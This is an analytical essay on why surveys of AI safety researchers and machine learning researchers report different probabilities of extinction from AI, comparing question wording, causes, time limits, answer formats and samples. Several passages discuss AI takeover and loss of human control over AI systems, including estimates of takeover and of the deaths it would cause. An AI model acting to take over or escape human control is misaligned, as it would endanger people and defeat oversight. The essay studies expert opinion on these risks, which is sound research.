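AI Impacts ran its fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports that the invitations went to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. AI Impacts received 2,052 answers, a response rate of about 10 percent. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained for the analysis. AI Impacts describes this on its website as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but its own 2023 round had over a thousand more respondents.

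On the general question, the median estimate doubled from 5 to 10 percent, but the mean rose only about an eighth, from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. Saying that researchers had become twice as worried would therefore exaggerate the change.

Portfolio also gives results for all three direct questions combined, with 1,489 answers. The mean was 18.2 percent, and 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, while 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports the same number of answers, with a mean of 18 percent and a median of 10 percent. Combining the three questions from the 2023 round in the same way, weighted by number of answers, gives a mean of 16.6 percent. On either measure, the mean rose by about two points in a little over a year.

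The combined figures mix answers to a broad question with answers to two narrower ones. The 51 percent is therefore the share of respondents who gave at least 10 percent to whichever version they received, not the share who gave at least 10 percent to extinction from AI at any time. The combined median also does not show whether the control question still produced higher answers than the general one. The combined mean is almost the same as the mean for the general question, so the other two versions together must also have averaged about 18 percent.

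Respondents in this round also expected powerful AI sooner. Their combined forecast gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of being feasible by 2042, compared with 2047 in the 2023 round and 2060 in the 2022 round. The larger shift, 13 years, came between 2022 and 2023, when the answers on extinction hardly changed. Researchers apparently did not treat an earlier date as a reason to expect a worse outcome, or else other developments reassured them at the same time.

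Machine learning researchers were evenly split on how fast AI should progress. When asked which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34 percent chose faster than the current pace, 34 percent slower and 29 percent the current pace. The share who wanted much slower progress rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 9 percent in 2024. About two-thirds of the alignment researchers surveyed by AE Studio seemed to support slowing or pausing AI development. The questions differed, but the results suggest that the two groups disagree about policy as well as about the probability of extinction.

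### Surveys by other groups

One organisation designed all four rounds, so it matters whether other groups find similar opinions. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) also covers machine learning researchers, and its questions on AI safety are about familiarity and priorities. On average, respondents reported moderate familiarity with safety research, and 68 percent wanted it to have a higher priority than it did then.

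This result fits well with the AI Impacts series, in which the share wanting a higher priority for safety research was 47 percent in 2016, 70 percent in 2023 and 72 percent in 2024. The definitions differed, however. The 2021 paper described AI safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. AI Impacts' definition covered any research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, and its examples included work on long-term existential risks. People could support either kind of research without thinking extinction likely, so the agreement confirms a general interest in safety but not the 5 percent median.

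In a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. This seems at first to contradict the AI Impacts results. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the researcher who sorted most of the written answers reports that people's concerns were more varied, immediate and social than talk of extinction implies.

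But a researcher who gives extinction a 10 percent chance at some distant time could still write about disinformation or jobs when asked what is worrying about AI. Portfolio makes a similar point, and AI Impacts' results support it. In the 2024 round, 83 percent of respondents said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46 percent said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Answers to the open question are good evidence that extinction is not what most AI researchers think about first, but they give no probability to compare with 5 or 10 percent.

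The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers from October 1 to 9, 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten gave at least a 10 percent chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. That is close to the shares in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment, but a catastrophe could be much less severe. Even if the 103 researchers were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points in either direction. The poll is therefore weak support for the AI Impacts figures, which remain the main evidence on how likely machine learning researchers think extinction is.

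### Medians by round and question

The general, control and 100-year rows within a round come from separate groups of people, but the HLMI row includes many people from each of those groups. Adding up the answers in a round would therefore count many respondents twice.

| Round | Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | HLMI, extremely bad outcome | At most 352 | 5% | Not stated |
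| 2022 | HLMI, extremely bad outcome | 559 | 5% | 14% |
| 2022 | General | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| 2022 | Control | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| 2023 | HLMI, extremely bad outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| 2023 | General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2023 | Control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| 2023 | 100-year | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| December 2024 | General | Part of the 1,489 below | 10% | 18.3% |
| December 2024 | General, control and 100-year combined | 1,489 | 10% | 18.2% |

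## Matching the event, the cause and the period

The questions put to the two groups differ in the event, its cause, the period and what respondents are asked to assume. If a respondent is consistent, widening the event, widening the cause or allowing more time can raise the probability but not lower it, while an added assumption can move it either way. Respondents are not always consistent, and one of the AI Impacts results goes in the opposite direction.

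### How bad the future has to be

Bensinger's two questions cover the widest range of outcomes. His respondents estimated the chance that the future would be worth "drastically less than it could have been", whereas AI Impacts' three direct questions concern human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Unlike AI Impacts' questions, Bensinger's would cover a future in which people live well and govern themselves, but badly designed AI leaves them stuck on one planet when they could have settled thousands.

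*Existential risk from AI survey results* includes comments from some respondents who noticed the problem. One was unsure whether to count a wonderful future that could have been far better, or only a ruined one, and gave 20 percent to both questions as a compromise. This person would have answered higher on the first reading and lower on the second. Another gave 50 percent to the misalignment question, counting futures in which AI shapes human preferences into something arbitrary and then satisfies them. People in such a future might be perfectly content, and the respondent doubted that it was a central example of what Bensinger meant.

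The wider event should therefore make the safety researchers' answers higher than they would have been on AI Impacts' wording, though nobody has measured by how much. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* considered a similar difference in wording for the 2008 conference poll, which covered only extinction caused by superintelligent AI before 2100. The poll's median was a quarter of the lower of Bensinger's two medians. For wording alone to explain this difference, the conference participants must have attributed no more than about a quarter of all existential risk from AI to that one outcome, and the rest to later disasters, disasters with survivors, and disasters involving weaker AI systems. The commenter found this unlikely, given what researchers in the field tended to focus on around 2008.

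### Extinction and disempowerment in the answers

AI Impacts deliberately made its direct questions broader than extinction, to include futures that effectively end humanity even if some people are still alive. It sees some evidence that respondents place only a small part of their probability on literal extinction. Several wrote in other kinds of disaster when they had the chance, and anecdotally, AI researchers seem to worry more about other things. The word "extinction" may also bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does, so a headline that mentions only extinction could mislead readers about both how respondents expect the disaster to happen and how many people would die.

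The 2026 summit survey also combined extinction and permanent disempowerment in one question, and respondents' comments suggest that the two can have very different probabilities. The respondent who put extinction below 10 percent still saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another thought full extinction would be fairly hard to bring about. But a third thought extinction would be quite likely once humans had ceded control, because ceding it would probably go badly whatever alignment methods people used.

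For the third respondent, the two probabilities should be close. For the first, disempowerment may account for most of the answer. Disempowerment is also the vaguer outcome, and one attendee wondered how much control most people have over their time even today. Everyone gave a single number covering both outcomes, so the survey's 25 percent cannot be split to get a median for extinction alone. The same is true of AI Impacts' 5 and 10 percent.

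### From takeover to extinction

A few individuals have published enough to make the conversion possible. In the discussion under the summit results, a commenter asked the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris for his probability of human extinction in the next ten years. Shlegeris instead gave his probability of an AI takeover in that period, about 35 percent. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt's analysis of what would follow a takeover. Greenblatt puts the chance of literal extinction at around 25 percent if a takeover happens.

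P(extinction through takeover) = P(takeover) × P(extinction, given takeover) = 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.09

One person's beliefs can therefore produce an answer of 35 percent or 9 percent, depending on the survey question. If a takeover counts as permanent and severe disempowerment, Shlegeris should answer at least 35 percent to AI Impacts' general question. He should answer about 9 percent to a question about extinction alone. The two answers differ by a factor of almost four, about the same as the lower end of the headline gap.

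According to the commenter, Greenblatt's 25 percent covers the 300 years after a takeover, so the chance that everyone will be dead in ten years must be lower than 9 percent. The 9 percent also leaves out extinction without a takeover, for instance through an engineered disease. Shlegeris described takeover as the main reason he expects massive loss of life in the next decade, so other routes would presumably add little over that period.

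A takeover that falls short of extinction could still kill billions of people. Greenblatt expects that, on average, a takeover would kill about half of the people now alive. If the quarter of takeovers that end in extinction kill everyone now alive, they account for 25 of those 50 percentage points. The other 25 must come from the three-quarters that leave survivors, so those takeovers would kill an average of one person in three (0.75 × 1/3 = 0.25), or more than two billion people. A survey that counted only extinction would leave out these deaths.

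The conversion also changes how individual estimates compare. Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent in the Los Angeles Times. That looks low beside Shlegeris's 35 percent for takeover, but not beside the converted figure of 9 percent.

Even estimates of the same event can be impossible to rank if they cover different periods or rest on different assumptions. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two higher estimates of the risk of extinction. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50 percent, without specifying a period in the cited statement. He could expect less risk than Hubinger in the next decade and still give a higher number if he expects most of the danger later. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated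 slowdown. Without that assumption, his estimate could be well below 70 percent, depending on how likely he thinks regulation or a slowdown is.

### What has to cause the disaster

Imagine that a dictator orders an obedient AI system to design a virus, and the virus kills everyone. This outcome counts under AI Impacts' general question, in which the cause is "future AI advances". It does not count under Bensinger's misalignment question, because the system did what the person deploying it intended. It probably does not count under AI Impacts' control question either, because the dictator controlled the system throughout.

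Bensinger's misalignment question thus asks about a wider event than the general question but a narrower cause. The wider event should raise the answers and the narrower cause should lower them, and it is unclear without more data which effect is larger. The control question is a better comparison. It asks about systems that humans are unable to control, while Bensinger's asks about systems that do not do what their deployers wanted. These causes overlap heavily, though not completely, so the main difference is the event.

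Bensinger's research question is harder to match with a question from another survey. The cause it specifies is a shortage of technical safety research, which one respondent took to cover much more than AI disasters. This respondent argued that a truly massive research effort might also fix failures of coordination between people, so the answer could include nuclear war and climate change. The respondent gave 10 percent for the research question and 5 percent for the misalignment question.

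Other respondents were unsure what it means for an AI system not to do what people intended, and their estimates depended on how they read the question. One gave 56 percent to the misalignment question, taking it to be about AI systems that do things systematically bad for the future, but would have given about 38 percent, about a third less, on a literal reading. The respondent pointed out that deployers' intentions may themselves be harmful, in which case the world could benefit from a system that ignores them. Another gave 96 percent but would have said about 85 if deaths caused by deployers' carelessness did not count as unintended.

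The 2026 summit survey did not specify a cause. Respondents could therefore include a nuclear war or a pandemic unrelated to AI, which should make the 25 percent median higher than an AI-only question would have produced, though how much higher is unclear. In the 2008 poll, the median for extinction from any cause was almost four times the median for extinction from superintelligent AI, but that was a different group, long before the recent progress in AI, so applying the same ratio in 2026 would be a mistake.

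Subtracting the other causes would be difficult even with a follow-up question. One summit respondent worried about a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. That war arguably belongs under AI Impacts' general question if AI caused the collapse, but not if something else did.

### Why the narrower question got the higher median

In both 2022 and 2023, the control question had twice the median of the general question, although it covers fewer disasters.

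Much of the apparent doubling comes from respondents answering in round numbers. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, 47 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent on the general question and 51 percent did so on the control question. A median of 10 requires about half of respondents to answer 10 or higher, so the general question fell just short and the control question just reached it. If another 4 percent of respondents had answered 10 instead of 5 on the general question, its median would also have been 10. On the 100-year question the share was 41 percent, further below half.

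Round numbers cannot explain why the mean was also higher. One likely reason is that the phrase "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in the control question suggests a specific way that extinction could happen. People often judge a specific scenario more probable than a vaguer description that includes it, because the specific one is easier to imagine. Psychologists call this the *conjunction fallacy*. The vaguer phrase "future AI advances" might bring to mind better translation or medical diagnosis, and a researcher then has to think of a way for such things to end in extinction.

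The grammar of the question may also have contributed to the difference. Respondents gave the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" the disaster. A hurried reader could take the inability for granted and estimate only how likely it is to end in extinction. That would be a conditional probability, like Greenblatt's 25 percent, and would usually be higher than the answer AI Impacts wanted. If most respondents had read the question this way, the difference would probably have been larger, so the misreading is unlikely to have been common. Nobody has tested either explanation.

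In a comparison with safety researchers, the choice between the general and control questions can double or halve the machine learning median, for reasons that have little to do with how likely respondents think a disaster is. The choice should depend on the wording of the question safety researchers were asked, not on which result looks more reasonable.

### How long the risk has to materialise

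Bensinger set no time limit, and neither did AI Impacts in its general and control questions. Its 100-year question, in the 2023 round, covered the years to 2123. The summit respondents answered in February 2026 about the years before 2100, a period of about 74 years.

A time limit seems to make little difference to machine learning researchers' estimates. In 2023, a limit of 100 years lowered the mean by only about a ninth. This comparison is approximate because different people answered the two questions, but it suggests that respondents expect nearly nine-tenths of the risk to fall within a century. The safety and governance researchers in the 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues spread the risk out more, since a limit of 50 years cut their median and mean by about half.

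A limit of 2100 falls between these two cases, but it should only slightly lower the estimates of people who expect powerful AI soon. The summit respondents' median date for a 50 percent chance of AGI was 2033, more than sixty years before the limit. Someone who thinks the decades after AGI will settle humanity's fate should give almost the same answer with or without the limit.

Machine learning researchers' expectations are harder to determine. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the December 2024 round gave a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2042, but put the same chance of machines being able to fully automate every occupation at 2098. The two milestones sound nearly identical, and the researchers who run the survey do not know why the dates are 56 years apart. A limit of 2100 should barely affect the risk estimate of a respondent who thinks in terms of HLMI.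 It would remove much of the risk for a respondent who thinks in terms of occupations, because the most dangerous machines would then arrive just as the period ends.

### What respondents have to assume

Only AI Impacts' HLMI question has respondents assume that HLMI will exist. If extremely bad outcomes require HLMI, multiplying the answer by the probability that HLMI will ever exist removes the assumption. An answer of 5 percent becomes 4.7 percent for someone who gives HLMI a 94 percent chance, and 2.5 percent for someone who gives it a 50 percent chance. The assumption should therefore raise the answers, but only slightly among people who are confident that HLMI will exist.

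The HLMI question had a lower mean in 2023 than any of the direct questions, so other differences between the questions must outweigh the effect of the assumption. The HLMI median has been less stable than AI Impacts' series suggests. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by another team, in which 524 authors from NeurIPS and ICML gave a median probability of 2 percent to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

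Assumptions about what people will do can affect risk estimates more than assumptions about what machines will be able to do. In the 2020 survey, the median estimate more than doubled when respondents assumed no further safety work by longtermists, effective altruists and rationalists. Kestin and Soares asked their Harvard audience about "unimpeded" development, and they list that condition among the likely reasons the audience's median was so far above that of AI researchers. They also list self-selection, the use of answer ranges and the two years of progress between the surveys.

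To convert a conditional estimate into an unconditional one, we need to know how likely the person thinks the condition is. Suppose Williams gave a 50 percent chance (an invented number) to a future with no regulation or coordinated slowdown. His 70 percent would then contribute 35 percentage points to an unconditional estimate, and he would have to add any risk from futures with regulation or a slowdown.

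### The MIT survey's 10 percent

Two survey results can be identical and still have almost nothing to do with each other. According to NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, more than 270 AI experts in a 2026 survey by the MIT AI Risk Initiative put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI at 10 percent. AI Impacts' latest median on the general question is also 10 percent, so the MIT figure could easily be mistaken for confirmation.

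In the MIT survey, however, catastrophic harm meant more than one million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. One million people is about one in eight thousand of the world's population. A cyberattack that cost more than $100 billion and killed nobody would count. The period was only five years, and the experts assumed that nobody would introduce more safeguards.

Human extinction, which AI Impacts asks about, would exceed the MIT threshold thousands of times over. A consistent expert who gives a 10 percent probability to harm that meets the MIT threshold within five years must therefore give no more than 10 percent to extinction from AI in the same period and under the same assumption. That answer does not limit the probability the expert can give to extinction over a century. Two experts could both answer 10 percent even if one expects frequent accidents that humanity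 survives and the other expects few accidents before one that causes extinction in 2060.

A comparison is even worse when it uses a share of respondents in place of a probability. In a 2022 survey of computational linguists, which Grace and colleagues also cite, 36 percent agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This event is closer to extinction than the one in the MIT survey, but the 36 percent is the share of respondents who found it plausible. Someone who put the chance at 2 percent could have agreed as readily as someone who put it at 60 percent.

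### Which questions can be paired

The grid below compares the questions put to safety researchers with AI Impacts' three direct questions. "Yes" means that the event, the cause and the period all match. "With care" means that one of them differs and the likely direction of its effect is known. "No" means that at least two differ, or that only the cause differs (AI advances in general versus loss of control) and the 2022 and 2023 results contradict the expected direction of the effect. The grid omits the HLMI question because no safety survey used its assumption and because respondents decide for themselves what counts as extremely bad.

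The only exact matches are Conjecture's two questions, which reused AI Impacts' wording, but Conjecture surveyed the staff of only one company. Neither of Bensinger's questions matches AI Impacts' general question, so his 20 to 30 percent is not comparable with its 5 percent, although this is the most familiar comparison. His misalignment question can be compared with AI Impacts' question about losing control of AI, with the caveat that his covers a wider range of outcomes.

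The 100-year question is the closest match for the summit survey, if we treat 74 and 100 years as roughly the same period. For December 2024, Portfolio gives a separate median only for the general question. That median can serve as a substitute, since the time limit made little difference in 2023.

In every pair marked "With care", the safety researchers answered a question that was broader or covered a longer period. Some of the gap between the medians in those pairs therefore comes from the wording, and asking both groups the same question should narrow it.

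| Question to safety researchers | General | Control | 100-year | Effect of the remaining difference on the safety answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 summit survey | No | No | With care | Raises it: causes other than AI count |
| Bensinger, misalignment question | No | With care | No | Raises it: wider event |
| Bensinger, research question | No | No | No | No usable pair |
| Clarke and colleagues, at any time | With care | No | No | Raises it: wider event |
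| Clarke and colleagues, within 50 years | No | No | No | No usable pair |
| Conjecture, any AI cause | Yes | No | With care | None beside the general question; raises it beside the 100-year question: no time limit |
| Conjecture, loss of control | No | Yes | No | None |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, superintelligent AI | No | No | No | No usable pair |

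## How the form of the question changes the answer

Two surveys can ask about the same event, cause and period and still get different answers if one asks for a percentage and the other asks for odds or for a sentence in the respondent's own words. The largest known effect of this kind is far bigger than the headline gap between safety researchers and machine learning researchers, but it was found among members of the public. We don't know how strongly the form of the question affects either group of researchers.

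### Small probabilities and percentages

Most people who answer in percentages choose a whole number, and the smallest above zero is 1 percent. Someone who thinks extinction has a one-in-a-million chance has to write 0.0001 percent, which few people ever have reason to do. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that frequencies may work better for probabilities below 1 percent. It also warns against comparing risks in the "1 in X" form, because some readers see the larger number and conclude that 1 in 700 is a greater risk than 1 in 500. A survey respondent who made the same mistake would write a larger X to express more danger.

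Morris (2023) explains in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually treat a very unlikely event as if it had no chance of happening, but overestimate its probability once someone asks them to consider it. A survey question about extinction is a request of this kind.

The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2024) describes an earlier survey in which it asked people in the United States how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1 percent, which some respondents may have used to mean "almost certainly not". But the median was about 15 percent, so at least half of the respondents gave about that figure or a higher one.

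People who agree on a number can still disagree about whether it is high. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who considered herself an optimist about technology because she put the risk at only 15 percent.

### The "1 in X" experiment

In an experiment with members of the public, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tried another way of asking the question. They published the result in 2023 in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, a report on a tournament in which experts and skilled forecasters estimated the risk of various disasters.

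AI Impacts describes the procedure in its FAQ but doesn't give the number of respondents. People first saw examples of rare events unrelated to AI, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, then gave their own probabilities as "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than those the public gave as percentages.

When asked for a percentage, members of the public gave a median estimate of 5 percent for extinction from any cause by 2100. Lowering that by six orders of magnitude would make it 1 in 20 million. With a world population of eight billion, a 5 percent risk implies 400 million expected deaths, and a risk of 1 in 20 million implies 400.

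The experiment changed both the examples and the format, and readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* disagreed about which mattered more. One blamed the format, since people mostly see odds used for lotteries and percentages used for elections. Another suspected the examples and proposed a test to separate the two. One group would see rare events as percentages, such as a 0.00001 percent chance that a newborn becomes US president, and the other would see common events as odds, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. The group shown odds should still give much lower estimates if the format is responsible, while the group shown percentages should do so if the examples are.

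Both explanations involve *anchoring*, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to numbers the person has just seen. The lightning example may pull answers down, and a scale from 0 to 100 may pull them up. The experiment therefore shows that the public's answers are unstable, but not that the lower ones are more accurate. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that nobody yet knows how best to ask for forecasts of improbable events, so the published numbers could be too high or too low.

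Checking people's past predictions would hardly help. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes two hypothetical forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower than that. It would take around a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, and around a trillion under another, to be 95 percent sure that the first forecaster would come out ahead. A person can therefore greatly overestimate very rare events and still have an excellent record on everything else.

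### Would a researcher write 5 and mean almost nothing?

Katja Grace doubts that rounding to whole percentages has much effect on the AI Impacts survey. She argues in the FAQ that a researcher who believes the risk is 0.0001 percent and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1. It is hard to see why that person would enter 5. If people who answered 5 percent really meant less than 1 percent, it is also unclear what people who answered 10 or 50 percent meant, and many respondents gave numbers like these.

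Grace accepts that many people who answered 0 or 1 percent may have meant far less than 1 percent, but this barely affects the averages. In the invented set of nine answers used earlier to explain the median, two people answered 1 percent. If both meant 0.0001 percent, the median would still be 5 percent and the mean would fall only from 16 to 15.8 percent.

Her argument works well against the idea that researchers had a tiny number in mind and rounded it up, but less well if they had no number in mind until they saw the question. Members of the public could also have entered 0 or 1 percent, yet their median was 5 percent, the same as the machine learning researchers' median on the general question in 2022 and 2023. With different examples and a different format, the public's estimates fell almost a millionfold. A sincere answer of 5 percent can apparently depend heavily on the form of the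 question.

Grace also notes that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once, and that it may not occur among people with a lot of quantitative training. Both are reasons to be cautious about applying the result to AI researchers. She adds that if the low answers reflected people's considered opinions, those who had thought more about advanced AI should give lower estimates, because they would have had time to compare extinction with other rare events. In her survey, they gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who already find the danger plausible have more reason to keep thinking about it.

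### Asking what worries researchers most

A survey can also avoid asking for probabilities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) gives the full results of the open-question survey mentioned earlier, which O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London ran in June and July 2024. They invited authors of recent AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. One question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", drew 3,718 written answers, which the team sorted by hand into about fifty categories, using up to three per answer.

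| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The usual summary, that 3 percent of AI researchers put existential risk first, is correct but depends on how the team defined its categories. Some people who wrote about alignment, control or disempowerment may have had an existential catastrophe in mind. The three categories add up to 8.4 percent, or less if some answers fell into more than one. Responsible AI UK also notes that few people who worried about misuse described a particular use, so their answers could refer to anything from fake reviews to engineered diseases. Even on the most generous count that seems reasonable, a large majority put something other than extinction first.

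O'Donovan and colleagues think open questions are a better way to learn what researchers believe. They criticise AI Impacts for treating its respondents as experts with special knowledge of the future and for leaving them no room to describe the risk in other terms. They also argue that surveys of predictions hide the uncertainty and variety of opinion that are normal in science. Based on studies of other technologies, they had expected the people closest to AI to be less certain about it than people slightly further from the work.

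The point about uncertainty is partly right, because AI Impacts' results show how much researchers disagree with one another but not how confident each one is. One researcher may write 10 percent after years of thought and another after ten seconds. Survey designers can address this by also asking for a confidence rating, as Clarke and colleagues did with safety and governance researchers in 2020. That would not satisfy someone who objects to predictions as such. Grace replies that guesses are unavoidable, since a government deciding whether to regulate a technology is already relying on guesses about its benefits and harms.

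### How 3 percent and 10 percent can both be true

The 3 percent does not contradict AI Impacts' latest median of 10 percent, because the open question measures researchers' priorities, which are only loosely connected to the probabilities they would give.

In the first group, a hundred researchers all give a 10 percent chance that AI will eventually cause extinction. They are also nearly certain that AI will soon fill election campaigns with disinformation. When asked for their greatest worry, 97 name disinformation and three name extinction. So 3 percent put extinction first, although the group's median probability of extinction is 10 percent.

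In the other group of a hundred researchers, 97 think extinction from AI is impossible and three think it is 90 percent likely. Three of the hundred again put extinction first, but the median probability is now zero. We can therefore infer almost nothing about the median from answers to the open question.

It is still odd to give extinction a 10 percent chance and worry more about something else. A 10 percent chance that eight billion people die means 800 million expected deaths, more than almost any other danger from AI could cause. Perhaps some researchers do not take their own estimates very seriously, which would support the view that the survey prompted them to produce a number. But few people rank their worries by expected deaths, and disinformation is easier to worry about because it is already happening.

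### Objections to the extinction questions

Some researchers invited to AI Impacts' 2023 survey objected to its questions, and several explained why to Scientific American. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey and declined to take part. He thought many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction. He objected particularly to questions that asked respondents to assume HLMI would exist, because almost any answer could then support an alarming conclusion.

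Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it. He complained that the survey invited speculation about extinction without explaining how it would happen, what the AI systems could do or when they would exist. He thought such vague scenarios distract from more urgent problems. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, said some people in AI shared this concern about the focus on existential risk in general. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face objected that the survey left out AI ethics conferences, which is a criticism of the sample more than of the questions.

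Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that the subject deserves at least one survey, though not at the expense of all others. To the suspicion that effective altruist funding had influenced the questions, she answered that she had written a detailed case against expecting AI to cause extinction. She also said that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people thought.

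Dietterich's objection to the assumption applies only to the HLMI question, which had a lower mean in 2023 than the three questions without that assumption. If AI Impacts acted on Van Erven's objection, the estimates might rise, since respondents gave higher answers to the more specific control question than to the general one. So neither objection shows that the wording inflated the results.

Dietterich's doubt about the quality of the answers is more serious. He does not believe that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and the survey does not ask them to justify their numbers. AI Impacts had test respondents think aloud as they took the survey so that it could find and correct confusing questions, but respondents can still answer a clear question hastily. Dietterich would prefer to fund research on each risk. Grace similarly calls the estimates rough in the FAQ and recommends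 more dedicated analysis over acting on the exact numbers.

### Would both groups be affected equally?

Changing the form of the question alters the ratio between two groups' estimates only if it changes them by different factors. The table starts from medians of 25 percent for safety researchers and 5 percent for machine learning researchers, and shows what would happen if a new format divided one or both of them by ten, an invented figure.

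| Answers that the new format divides by ten | Safety median | Machine learning median | Safety median divided by machine learning median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group's | 25% | 5% | 5 |
| Both groups' | 2.5% | 0.5% | 5 |
| Only machine learning researchers' | 25% | 0.5% | 50 |
| Only safety researchers' | 2.5% | 5% | 0.5 |

The form of the question may affect machine learning researchers more than safety researchers. Commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one of the institute's employees gave the personal opinion that the format had influenced the tournament's experts less than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views. Safety researchers often discuss the probability of catastrophe, so many of them probably have a number in mind before they are surveyed. Few machine learning researchers have thought about it as much. If this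 reasoning is right, the two groups would look more alike if asked for percentages than if asked for odds after examples of rare events.

Another commenter replied that the effect on experts could be smaller and still be enormous. If the new format lowered the public's answers a millionfold and the experts' answers ten thousandfold, the employee would be correct, but the experts' published estimates would still depend almost entirely on the format. An answer that stays the same in every format can also be poorly founded. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* claims that people in the safety community have come to use high estimates to show their commitment. Someone who repeats a familiar number for that reason would probably give it in any format.

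No published survey appears to have tested how the form of the question affects safety researchers' answers. AI Impacts randomly assigned different wordings to machine learning researchers. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports safety researchers' answers to two questions, but the questions were about different causes, so the difference in the answers cannot be attributed to form. Bensinger's suspicion about the answer options in the 2020 survey also remains untested.

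If safety researchers were asked the open question, most would presumably name a catastrophe, since preventing one is their job. The large contrast with 3 percent would show little about how likely either group thinks a catastrophe is.

Better ways to ask about small probabilities would be more useful. Morris describes the Forecasting Research Institute's plans to ask people whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning, and to test forecasters in simulated worlds where the true probabilities are known. One reader suggested having people first choose a range, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. To find out how much of the gap depends on the form of the question, a survey would have to use such a method with a random half of each group and ask the other half for percentages.

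## Matching the samples

Two surveys with identical wording can produce different results because they reached different people. AI Impacts selects machine learning researchers by a clear rule, contacting recent authors at named venues. No comparable list of AI safety researchers exists, so each survey organiser has to decide whom to count.

### Who counts as a safety researcher

An organiser can go by where people work, by what they have published, or by how they describe themselves.

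Conjecture's survey of its own staff selected people by employer alone. Bensinger also started from employers, but relied on his contacts there to decide whom to include. According to *Existential risk from AI survey results*, the contact at the Future of Humanity Institute included a fairly large group and thought that five to eight of them might not belong. Two members of the institute's general staff answered, and both gave 10 percent on the research question. A list of employers also leaves out anyone who studies AI safety at an unlisted university or company.

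Selecting safety researchers by their publications would most closely match AI Impacts' own method, but none of the safety-community surveys did this. Doing so would produce a rather different group. It could include people who work on formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification), which Grace and colleagues gave as an example of AI safety research when they asked how much priority such research deserves. Someone can publish on formal verification for years without forming a view on extinction. The group would leave out governance researchers who write policy reports and technical researchers who post their results on forums.

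Surveys can also identify researchers by self-description, which requires no list. Bensinger did this with tick boxes for technical and strategy work. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, relied on self-description more heavily. Its participants identified their own expertise across 24 kinds of AI risk and, apart from a question on overall concern, rated only the risks they said they knew about. The weakness of this method is that the labels people choose are related to their opinions. A commenter on the 2026 summit survey pointed out that people who worry about today's AI systems, and do not expect AGI soon, often call themselves AI ethicists. A call for safety researchers would miss many of them.

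| Definition | Surveys that used it | Whom it adds | Whom it drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Conjecture; Bensinger and Clarke and colleagues in part | Staff of safety organisations who do other work | Safety researchers at employers not on the list |
| Publications | None of the safety-community surveys | Authors on robustness or verification with no view on extinction | Governance researchers, forum writers, staff of companies that publish little |
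| Own description | AE Studio; Bensinger's tick boxes | Anyone who claims the label | People who do similar work under another name |

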